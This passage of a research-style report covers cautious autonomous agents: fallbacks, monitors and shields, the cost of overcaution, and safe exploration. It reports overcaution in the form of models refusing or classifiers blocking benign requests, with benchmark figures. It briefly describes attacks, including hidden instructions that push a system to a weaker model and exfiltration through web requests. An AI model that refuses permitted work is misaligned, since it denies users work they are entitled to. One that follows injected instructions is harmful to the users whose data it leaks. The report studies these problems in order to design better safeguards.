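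The standard remedy for this in databases is a *transaction*, a group of changes that takes effect either completely or not at all. If the agent does the whole move inside one transaction, the database can undo the unfinished work when the monitor halts the agent. This fallback works at any point before the transaction ends.

Rolling back a transaction doesn't undo every step. The database can't recall an email the agent has sent to a customer. In MySQL, a widely used database, most commands that change a table's structure take effect permanently at once, along with any earlier changes in the same transaction. A paused agent may also hold its transaction open while it waits for approval, which can prevent other programs from changing the same records and, as with the idling taxis, does more harm the longer the agent waits.

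The order of the steps can matter more than the monitor. The agent could copy all the records, check the copy, direct other programs to the new table and delete the old one last. If it also keeps the copy up to date as records change, it can stop safely at almost any time before the deletion. A designer can enforce this by having the monitor check the whole plan before the first step and mark the points where the agent can safely stop. When the monitor detects something unfamiliar, the agent can continue to the next safe point or go back to the last one, whichever is less risky.

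### When the fallback is uncovered too

A fallback verified in ordinary conditions may never have run in the state where the agent needs it. Copying an old policy, as SPIBB does, has the same problem if the old policy never encountered that state either.

One precaution is for the switch to check that the proof or data for the fallback will still apply. Let C be the set of states where it does. The advanced controller may act only if every possible next state is in both R and C, and the fallback must be able to stay within C once it takes over. For example, a car whose brakes haven't been tested on ice would turn back before reaching an icy road. This works if the agent approaches the edge of C gradually and can recognise it, but it can't help when a pedestrian lands in front of the car from another lane.

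Another precaution is to choose a fallback that depends on as little as possible. Suppose the main controller fails in one situation in 1,000 and the fallback in one in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together in one situation in 100,000. If the fallback relies on the same map and sensors, and fails whenever the main controller does, both fail together in one in 1,000. Cruise's pullover relied on the map and on how the car classified the impact, and both were wrong. Once the car had stopped, staying put required only working brakes.

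Designers can also put one fallback behind another, but the last one has to work without a backup. When taxis stalled in San Francisco, the last fallback was often a firefighter or police officer who moved the car by hand. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that city officials and Waymo agreed at a later city hearing that this relied too much on first responders.

If the agent is already in a state where neither controller has any support, no switch can guarantee safety, and a robust planner may rate all its options equally. Some general knowledge may still apply. Halving a car's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter and gives it more time to react, whatever the unfamiliar object ahead turns out to be. A software agent can save a record of what it has changed so that someone can repair the damage later. These are sensible last resorts, but they are still defaults and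 can be wrong, as slowing down would be for a car on a railway crossing.

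## What does too much caution cost?

An agent is overcautious when it stops, refuses or asks even though it would have been acceptable to act. The effects are easy to miss because people rarely file incident reports about tasks an agent should have finished. Overcaution can delay work or leave it undone, as with the stalled taxis, and sometimes a person comes to harm because an agent withheld help. Over time, people who get too many warnings also stop reading them or turn them off, so the warnings no longer protect them when they need it.

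### The break-even probability

Suppose an action brings a benefit B if it is harmless and a loss H if it does harm, which happens with probability p. If the agent stops, it gives up the benefit and may also cause a loss C, for instance through delay. Acting is worth (1 − p)B − pH on average and stopping is worth −C. The two are equal at

p* = (B + C) / (H + B).

The numerator is the loss from stopping when the action would have been harmless. The denominator is the harm avoided plus the benefit given up. The agent should stop only if p is above p*. When C is zero, this is the earlier rule for choosing between failing open and failing closed, solved for p.

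For the disk agent, B is 10 and H is 100. If the cautious alternative has a positive value, C is negative.

| Cautious alternative | Value | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Archive the directory | 4 | 0.055 |
| Stop, with disk space to spare | 0 | 0.09 |
| Stop, with the disk about to fill up | −20 | 0.27 |
| Stop, when stopping does as much damage as a bad deletion | −100 | 1 |

An agent loses little by being cautious when it has something else useful to do, so giving it an archive command may help more than tightening its risk limit.

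Suppose the agent can only delete or stop, and it meets 1,000 directories that each carry a 3% risk of a harmful deletion. With a risk limit of 0.01, it stops every time. This prevents 30 harmful deletions, which would have done 3,000 units of harm, but it also gives up 970 useful ones, worth 9,700 units. The limit causes a net loss of 6,700 units, which would not appear in a log of harmful deletions.

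Any risk limit implies a view about how bad the harm is. If the only loss from stopping is the benefit, a limit of 0.1 is right when the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, and a limit of 0.001 is right when it is 999 times as large. A designer who can't say which ratio is closer to the truth has no basis for choosing between the limits.

### Why most alarms about rare harms are false

An agent seldom knows p directly. It has an alarm, and the meaning of an alarm depends on how common the harm is. Let π be the share of actions that are harmful, t the share of harmful actions that set off the alarm, and f the share of harmless ones that do. The probability that an alarm is right is

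πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, and one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, the 100 harmful ones set off 95 alarms and the 99,900 harmless ones set off 1,998. Only about one alarm in 22 (4.5%) is correct, even though most people would call this monitor accurate.

The alarm still raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 4.5%, but that is below the disk agent's break-even point of 9%, so if stopping is the only alternative, the agent should delete. If it can also ask the user, that may be better. If asking reduces the payoff by 1 and the user knows whether they need the directory, asking is worth about 8.5 and deleting without asking about 5.0. When there is no alarm, deleting without asking is worth almost 10, so the agent should not ask.

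For an alarm to justify stopping, the ratio t/f has to exceed

[(1 − π) / π] · [p* / (1 − p*)],

which is about 100 here. The monitor's ratio is 47.5. Catching every harmful action would raise it only to 50, so the designer should work on the false alarms instead and get them below about 0.95%.

All this assumes that someone knows π. In an uncovered state, harm may be much more common. If one action in 20 were harmful there, the same alarm would be right 71% of the time. (That assumes the monitor's error rates stay the same in unfamiliar states, which is doubtful.)

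### What ProbGuard's interventions cost

Wang and colleagues measured what their monitor, ProbGuard, prevented and what drawbacks it had. They tested it on a household agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, that worked through simulated tasks. When the agent's estimated probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, ProbGuard either halted the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue. The last column below is calculated from their results.

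| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| Halt below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 0.9 |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.9 |
| Halt below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 1.1 |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.3 |
| Re-prompt below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.4 |

Halting at a threshold of 0.9, which allows a 10% risk, prevented nearly all the unsafe runs but also lost more than four-fifths of the completed tasks. The last increase in the threshold, from 0.7 to 0.9, prevented 2.6 more unsafe runs in every 100 and lost 9.9 more completed tasks, nearly four for each unsafe run prevented.

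Re-prompting lost far fewer completed tasks because a warned agent can look for a safe way to finish. It led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than halting at 0.5. But it still left 14% of runs unsafe, so the choice depends on how bad an unsafe run is compared with a lost task. Re-prompting is the best option in the table if an unsafe run is as bad as losing two completed tasks, but halting at 0.9 is best if it is as bad as losing ten.

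The monitor's interventions were better timed than chance. An agent that halted at random before taking any action, often enough to complete only 10.42% of its tasks, would still have been unsafe in about 7% of runs.

The driving tests were less encouraging. On safe runs, the false alarm rate was zero at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.7, ProbGuard warned of one collision more than 38 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms could not distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but in one scenario the warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation.

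### Refusing harmless requests

Language models have their own form of overcaution, called *over-refusal*, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. An early test, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts with alarming wording. A later one, OR-Bench, has many more. Current models have nearly exhausted XSTest, as Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, found when he ran six models on ten public test sets in August 2026. The newer FalseReject still catches them out. These are the shares of harmless prompts that three of the models failed to answer:

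| Test | Claude Opus 5 refused | Separate classifier blocked Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | Gemini 3.1 Pro refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 6.2% | 17.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject | 15.7% | 13.0% | 26.3% | 27.1% |

The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest refusal rate on FalseReject, at 45.2%. These tests use prompts that look dangerous, so ordinary users get far fewer refusals.

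The classifier in the table is a separate program that screens requests to Opus 5. Over all 7,664 prompts, including some harmful ones, the classifier blocked 794 and the model itself refused 790. Training the model to refuse less would leave the classifier's blocks, about half of the total, in place.

A safeguard can also leave most people unaffected and still make a model close to useless for a biologist, a difference that averages hide. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers passed some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, while another, Vals AI, found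 that nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions met a refusal.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful measurement in biology. It has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the protein. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, and the "dual-use" version uses one from a dangerous pathogen or a toxin.

| Model | Refused benign | Refused dual-use |
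|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Opus more than doubled its refusals of benign work between versions 4.6 and 4.7. Version 4.6 already refused all the dual-use requests, so the increase was pure overcaution.

Comparing Opus 4.6 with Grok is harder. Weidener and colleagues rank Grok first on a score that subtracts the refusal rate for benign requests from the rate for dual-use requests, but this score weights a missed danger and a needless refusal equally. If one request in 1,000 is dual-use, Opus 4.6 refuses about 1,650 more benign requests than Grok for each additional dual-use request it refuses. That is far too many for most harms, but it might be justified to prevent a pandemic. The dual-use prompts also describe legitimate research, so refusing some of them may be a mistake too.

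Refusals do more harm when an agent works in steps, because a single refusal can end the job. If a protein-design pipeline had four steps, and a model refused each one independently at the rate it refuses benign requests, Grok would finish 89% of the time, Opus 4.6 about 20%, and Opus 4.7 less than 1%. In practice, refusals probably cluster in the same jobs, which would make the true completion rates higher.

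Anthropic has since loosened some of these safeguards. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

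Anthropic deliberately kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity with the more capable Fable 5.1, accepting that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses. The break-even formula supports more caution here because a model that can do more damage has a larger H, so a lower probability of harm justifies stopping. This doesn't establish whether the margin is the right size.

Withholding help can do harm. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that restrictive models hamper security teams during live incidents while their attackers face no such limits. The damage an intruder does while the defenders look for another tool belongs in C. In *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, hadad (2026) describes a precaution that makes an attack more likely to work. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, a classifier detects the hacking content, and the system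 switches to a weaker model that is easier to fool. hadad also objects to agents that lock users out of their own systems, and thinks an agent that won't do a task should just stop and say so.

### Prompts that people stop reading

Until recently, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Each approval takes only a second, but people who are asked to approve every action stop paying close attention over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*.

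Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users are inattentive, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 999 of every 1,000 commands if only one were harmful.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

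The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why the classifier was replacing most of the prompts. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% within the same kind of session is hard to explain without fatigue.

People pay more attention to some questions than to others. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, although many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger.

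Users can catch more dangerous commands when the agent asks less often. Suppose a session contains 100 commands, one of them dangerous, and the user catches it 17% of the time if the agent asks about it in the first 50 prompts and 5% of the time after that. If the agent asks about every command, the user catches the dangerous one 11% of the time on average. If the agent asks only about the ten riskiest commands, and these include the dangerous one nine times out of ten, the user catches it 15% of the time and answers a tenth as many questions.

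A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses the permission checks, and many users have written standing rules that approve whole classes of commands. A designer should count users who bypass checks when comparing safeguards. A strict monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions but leads a quarter of its users to disable it prevents 71% of the harm. One that catches 85% and loses only 5% of its users prevents 81%.

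The automatic classifier also has drawbacks. At Gusto, a company that uses it, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, and nobody has reported how many of those blocks were necessary. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### A safeguard designed to stay out of the way

Fighter pilots had the same trouble with ground-collision warnings. They fly low and dive on purpose, so a system that warns early enough for a slow reaction keeps interrupting normal flying. In 2014, the US Air Force put the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) into its F-16s. It takes over the controls instead of relying on the pilot to react. It predicts the path of an emergency recovery, compares it with a map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

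The collision-avoidance system's developers ranked its requirements. The first was "do no harm", which the FAA VAIL Project explains as not making safety worse, the second was not to impede the pilot, and the third was to avoid collisions. This order makes sense because pilots would disable a system that kept seizing the controls, and it would then prevent no collisions.

Taking over can be less intrusive than a warning because it can happen later. As a rough example, suppose a jet is in a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. Rolling upright uses 100 metres if it takes a second, and a hard pull-up at five times the force of gravity then uses about 130 more. Without safety margins, the automatic system can wait until the jet is 230 metres above the ground. A warning that allows the pilot three more seconds to react has to sound at 530 metres,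 when the pilot may already intend to pull up in time. By 230 metres, a pilot who meant to recover would normally have started.

Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment to intervene because its fallback is fast and well tested, and because the terrain map shows where the ground is. Waiting would not help with a hazard the map does not cover, such as an unmapped mast. The design is still a good model for software agents whose early steps are reversible. The disk agent could list, read and archive files without interruption, and the monitor could step in only when the agent is about to delete something permanently.

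### Does the precautionary principle help?

The *precautionary principle*, long debated in environmental law, concerns how cautious to be under ignorance. It comes in many versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions would halt any activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it is safe.

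In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacks strong versions of the precautionary principle. He accepts the weak versions, as he thinks almost everyone does. He objects that precautions carry risks too. Strict testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market, but it also keeps good ones from patients who need them. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. If a possible serious harm is enough to rule out an option, the principle rules out regulating, not regulating and everything in between, so anyone who applies it consistently has no option left. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks, especially the risks of leaving things as they are.

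The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that Sunstein leaves out proportionality. On Steel's account, a usable version of the principle specifies how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution follows. The precaution must then pass a test of *consistency*, which means that the same version, applied to the precaution itself, does not rule it out. Among the precautions that pass, those with lower costs should be preferred, which Steel calls *efficiency*. A version that rules out every option fails the consistency test, and the remedy is to change its conditions rather than give up on precaution.

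Suppose a monitor stops the disk agent whenever the evidence does not rule out an irreversible loss. When the disk has space to spare, this rule passes Steel's test because it forbids deletion but not stopping. When the disk is about to fill up, stopping could also cause an irreversible loss, so the rule forbids the monitor's own response. Archiving may still pass if it frees enough space. Sunstein's charge therefore holds against a monitor that applies its rule to actions but never to stopping, as most of the monitors described here do.

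The Cruise crash is a harder case because someone could get hurt whether the car moved or stayed put, so a rule against any possible serious injury would forbid both. Steel's approach would require more specific evidence. An unexplained impact is a specific reason to fear that someone is under the car, while a rear-end collision is a general hazard of standing in a road, so the revised rule favours staying put, which seems right. But a designer who already knows the answer they want can usually find a version of the principle that gives it, and choosing between versions takes much the same judgements about likelihood and severity as the break-even formula.

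Steel's test needs only rough comparisons, which helps when nobody can put a number on p. But it doesn't remove Sunstein's problem when the agent knows equally little about acting and stopping. Any version of the precautionary principle strict enough to rule out one will then rule out the other, so the principle gives the agent no reason to prefer either.

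## How can an agent learn about uncovered states safely?

If an agent avoids every uncovered state, it never collects the data that would show some of them to be safe. For example, if a shield blocks an action until about 300 harmless tries have shown that its risk is within a 1% limit, the agent can never make the first try. A mentor can sometimes supply the missing information, as described earlier. Otherwise, the agent needs a way to explore without causing the harm it is trying to learn about.

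### Optimism about the unknown

RMAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in *R-MAX* (2002), avoids this trap by assuming high rewards for untried actions. The agent follows the best plan under that assumption and replaces the assumed rewards with estimates as it collects data.

If the plan uses only well-tried actions, it must be close to optimal, because it ranked highest even though the model overestimates all the alternatives. If the plan leads to a poorly known action, the agent learns about that action. The number of such actions is limited, so the agent eventually has nothing left to learn. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that it reaches a near-optimal average reward in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

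Optimism is no use, however, if one of those actions destroys the agent.

### Expanding from safe ground

Suppose a robot stands on a frozen lake. The ice must be at least 10 cm thick to hold the robot, which can measure the thickness only where it stands. RMAX would send it over unmeasured ice in search of reward. A maxmin robot with no other information would stay put, because the ice a metre away could be any thickness.

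The robot can do better if the thickness changes gradually. Suppose it never changes by more than 2 cm per metre. Mathematicians call this a *Lipschitz* condition, and the limit, L = 2, is the Lipschitz constant. If the ice is t cm thick at position x₀, its thickness at x is at least

t − L · |x − x₀|,

so the robot can safely go another (t − 10)/2 metres.

| Robot's position | Measured thickness | Safe as far as |
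|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 20 cm | 5 m |
| 5 m | 16 cm | 8 m |
| 8 m | 13 cm | 9.5 m |
| 9.5 m | 11 cm | 10 m |
| 10 m | 10.2 cm | 10.1 m |

The robot's moves get shorter as the ice gets thinner. If its measurements can be off by 1 cm, it has to use the lowest value each could have, so its first move is 4.5 m instead of 5 m. The ice may be thick again beyond 15 m, but if the only way there is over ice that might not hold the robot, it will never find out.

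*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea to search for the best setting of a system while keeping every trial above a safety threshold. Its algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from settings already known to be safe. In each round it tries a setting that might be the best or one that might enlarge the safe set. One application was therapeutic spinal cord stimulation.

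A stimulator can jump from one setting to any other, but a robot has to travel. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapt the method to this case. Their agent knows where each move leads, but not which states are safe. The algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats four steps:

1. It rates a state s as safe if some state s′ in the current safe region satisfies l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here l(s′) is the lowest plausible safety value at s′, d is the distance, and h is the safety threshold.
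2. It keeps only the states that the agent can reach in one move from the safe region, and from which it can return through states rated safe.
3. Among these, it looks for *expanders*, where a favourable measurement would let it rate more states as safe.
4. It sends the agent by a safe route to the expander with the most uncertain value, takes a measurement and updates its estimates.

The second step adds *returnability*, which requires the robot to have a safe way back. Suppose the lake has a ridge that the robot can slide down but not climb. The ice below may be thick enough to pass the first step, but the robot stays above the ridge unless it has another safe way back. Without this rule, it could reach a spot that is safe for the moment but leaves it with no safe move.

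Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds every state it could safely reach, up to a small tolerance. They tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of part of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a hill too steep for a rover and a crater it could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, the simulated rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. It soon got stuck without the return rule, and without the safety threshold it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A version that ignored expanders stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

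The proof did not cover this test, though. It requires confidence intervals that extend at least

√( 300 · γ · log³(t/δ) )

standard deviations either side of the estimate after t measurements, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure and γ is the most that t measurements could reveal. Even if γ were only 1, the interval for t = 100 and δ = 0.05 would extend about 360 standard deviations each way. The experiment used 1.4. A move that only just passed therefore had about an 8% chance of breaking the limit, even if the statistical model was right. The rover had some extra protection because the limit was a slope of 25 degrees, and it could climb 30.

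Safe exploration can also waste effort. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for expanding the safe set in every direction, even those already known to be poor. Under SafeOpt, a robot heading for a hut on the east shore would also survey the ice to the west. The paper's method expands the safe set only in directions where the best option might still lie.

### When the smoothness assumption fails

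Turchetta and colleagues say that without some prior knowledge, no agent can ensure that every state it visits is safe, for instance if safety can change abruptly from one state to the next. Suppose a warm spring under the lake makes the ice thin by 6 cm per metre. The ice could then be too weak to hold the robot less than 2 m from the start, but a robot that relies on L = 2 would still set off for the 5 m mark.

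A larger L is safer but can bring back the trap. If the robot moves a metre at a time and L is above 10, it can't take its first step from ice 20 cm thick. The robot can learn from its measurements that L is too low, but not that it is high enough. The steepest change in the table, 1.6 cm per metre, is consistent with a limit of 2 but is only weak evidence about the next metre.

According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), popular variants of SafeOpt use the statistical model's confidence intervals to decide which inputs are safe, as the Mars test did, rather than a Lipschitz bound L. Those intervals depend on their own smoothness assumption, which the designer still has to get right.

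For software agents, it is hard to find a distance for which any such assumption holds. On a Unix system, `rm -r build/*` empties a directory called "build". Replacing the slash with a space makes the command delete nearly everything in the current directory. A distance based on the number of files affected would separate these two commands better than one based on spelling, but it wouldn't distinguish a worthless file from a vital one.

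### Learning while a shield is running

An agent does not need a distance if it learns the risk of each action from its own attempts. In August 2026, Brorholt and colleagues tested shields that do this during training. Their agent knows which states can follow each action (the transition graph) but not how likely each one is, and it starts with no data. By default, the system re-estimates these probabilities from the agent's experience and builds a new shield every 1,000 episodes.

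By default, the shield allows an action only if it has at least a 95% chance of staying safe for 100 steps. If no action passes, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the safest. The default shield is *robust*, which means it uses the worst probabilities in each interval, while an *optimistic* shield uses the best. The default intervals narrow quickly but carry no statistical guarantee. Intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality carry a guarantee but need more data.

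Brorholt and colleagues ran 21 configurations 100 times each. The five simulated environments had between 202 and 2,000 states each: one aircraft avoiding another, an ant passing a predator, a field of sinkholes, a crossroads, and a course of checkpoints around a gravity well.

At the crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping into an unsafe state, and then follows it for 100 steps. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the risky road, even though training penalised violations. Its average reward was 9.57, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With the default shield, it took the safe road and earned 5.12 with no unsafe episodes. Shields with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer produced the same results as no shield.

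In the gravity environment, later checkpoints are riskier and each step costs a little:

| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Built from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Robust, default intervals | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Robust, Hoeffding intervals | −2.56 | 0.0% |

The default shield was about as safe as the one built from the true probabilities, but its agent earned less than half as much reward. With Hoeffding intervals, the agent was perfectly safe but lost more in step penalties than it earned at checkpoints.

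For the first 1,000 episodes, the robust shields had no data and rated every action unsafe, so they mostly used the fallback, which kept the agent moving because it always allows at least one action. The optimistic shields rated almost every action safe from the start. After the first update, the default shield changed so much that rewards fell in three environments until the agent adapted. Under the default shield, at least one action usually met the limit after one or two updates in every environment except the aircraft one. The Hoeffding intervals sometimes never became narrow enough for this.

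The robust shields were not always safer. In the aircraft environment, the agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, so the estimates for that route became more precise. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the familiar route has an estimated risk of 7% to 9%, while an untried route has a true risk of 2% but an estimated range of 0% to 50%. Both exceed the 5% limit in the worst case, so the fallback keeps the agent on the familiar route. An optimistic shield would let it try the other route.

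Brorholt and colleagues had the agent choose a random action on 5% of steps, including actions the shield would block, which left about five steps unprotected in a 100-step episode. When they restricted the random choices to permitted actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route. This made no significant difference to rewards in some environments, but in the predator and gravity environments it kept the agent from finding better routes. The agent therefore sometimes needed actions that its shield would have blocked, which is tolerable in a simulator but hard to accept in an aircraft.

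Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it over time. But in a real system, this allows the most risk when the agent has the least data. They also suggest directing the agent's random actions towards poorly explored states, which would at least get more information from each risk. In a different approach, by Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), experts specify which quantities are unknown and how the shield should infer them as it runs. The shield keeps a probabilistic safety guarantee while it learns, provided the experts have described the system correctly.

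### The value of keeping options open

Economists have studied a related choice between acting now and learning first. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when its future value is uncertain. Development is permanent, but preserving the land leaves both options open. If people may learn more about the land's value later, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, which economists call *quasi-option value*. This benefit exists even for a decision maker who is not averse to risk.

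The disk agent has the same choice. With a 5% chance that deletion does harm, deleting now is worth 4.5. Suppose that waiting a week lowers every payoff by 0.5 but lets the agent find out whether anyone needs the directory. There is a 95% chance that deletion will turn out to be safe, and otherwise the agent can archive the directory, so waiting is worth 9.2 after the 0.5 reduction. If the agent waited and learned nothing, it would get only 4.0.

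*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates two measures that people often confuse. The quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the agent waits, which is 9.2 − 4.0 = 5.2 here. The other measure, named after the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, is the net value of waiting, which is 9.2 − 4.5 = 4.7. The agent should compare waiting with acting now, so it needs the second figure.

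The OECD gives three conditions for quasi-option value, the value of delaying a decision to learn more first: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. An agent that stops at an unfamiliar directory and does nothing to find out more doesn't meet the third condition, so its caution has no quasi-option value. Waiting may also do irreversible harm, for example if the disk is about to fill up.

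The agent can seek information itself by opening a few of the files, which changes nothing important. Suppose it would find signs of personal work in 80% of the directories that matter and 10% of those that don't, and it plans to archive the directory if it finds such signs and delete it otherwise. At p = 0.05, this plan is worth about 8.1, compared with 4.5 for deleting the directory unseen. At p = 0.1, it is worth about 6.8, so even a maxmin agent, which would otherwise archive for 4, looks first. But if p could be anything from 0 to 1, the plan's worst case would be −16.8, and the maxmin agent would archive the directory regardless of what it found.

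### Which actions can an agent undo?

A probe is useful only if the agent can undo it. Classical planning theory calls an action reversible if later actions can restore the starting state, a definition that *POLAR* (2026) cites for agents that use tools. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set stricter conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without a person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. They sort tool calls into five classes of reversibility and treat any call they don't recognise as irreversible.

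Restoring an earlier state exactly can still destroy other people's work. In one set of experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy also erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Deleting a new database table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted a row that another user had added.

Reading can also cause harm, because a web request can carry private data out. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. Requiring approval only when the agent was about to change something would have caught 18 of them. Also requiring approval for web visits once the agent had read any data would have caught all 29, while adding only nine approval requests over 1,209 harmless runs.

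The reversibility classes are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue covers 536 tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the catalogue, and most of the others were stricter. A designer should therefore test the undo procedure for a tool classed as "reversible" before letting an agent experiment freely with it.

### Dry runs, real and imagined

An agent can also try an action on a copy of its environment first. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that tests each countermeasure on a digital twin, a model of the current network, before using it on the real one. The test can show, for example, that isolating a suspicious machine would cut off the only working DNS server, which other machines need to look up addresses. The agent may carry out only reversible countermeasures on its own, and it must write a script to undo each one.

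RMAX's optimism makes sense again in a copy that the agent can reset. The disk agent could clone the user's system, delete the strange directory there and see which programs fail. If the clone is isolated, the agent can try the most doubtful actions first without assuming smoothness.

An easier substitute is to have a language model predict the result of an action. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent that predicts what page would follow a click on "Purchase" and changes its plan if it foresees an unintended charge. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested how much such predictions help. They gave three open-weight models 1,590 decisions in a text-based household game where a planner could work out the best action. Seeing the true result of each option raised the models' accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points,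 while predicting the results themselves changed it by at most 1.2 points. The smallest model, Llama-8B, predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed.

Imagining did help over whole games, raising the success rate of one model, Qwen-27B, from 81.3% to 90.3%, about as much as seeing the true results did. But just reminding the model of what it had already seen produced two-thirds of that gain. Imagination seems to help an agent use what it knows, so it is a poor way to investigate an uncovered state, where the agent lacks the knowledge it needs.

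A real dry run is limited by what the copy contains. The cloned system would show whether a program needs the directory, but not whether the user wants to keep the photographs inside, since no program fails when they disappear.
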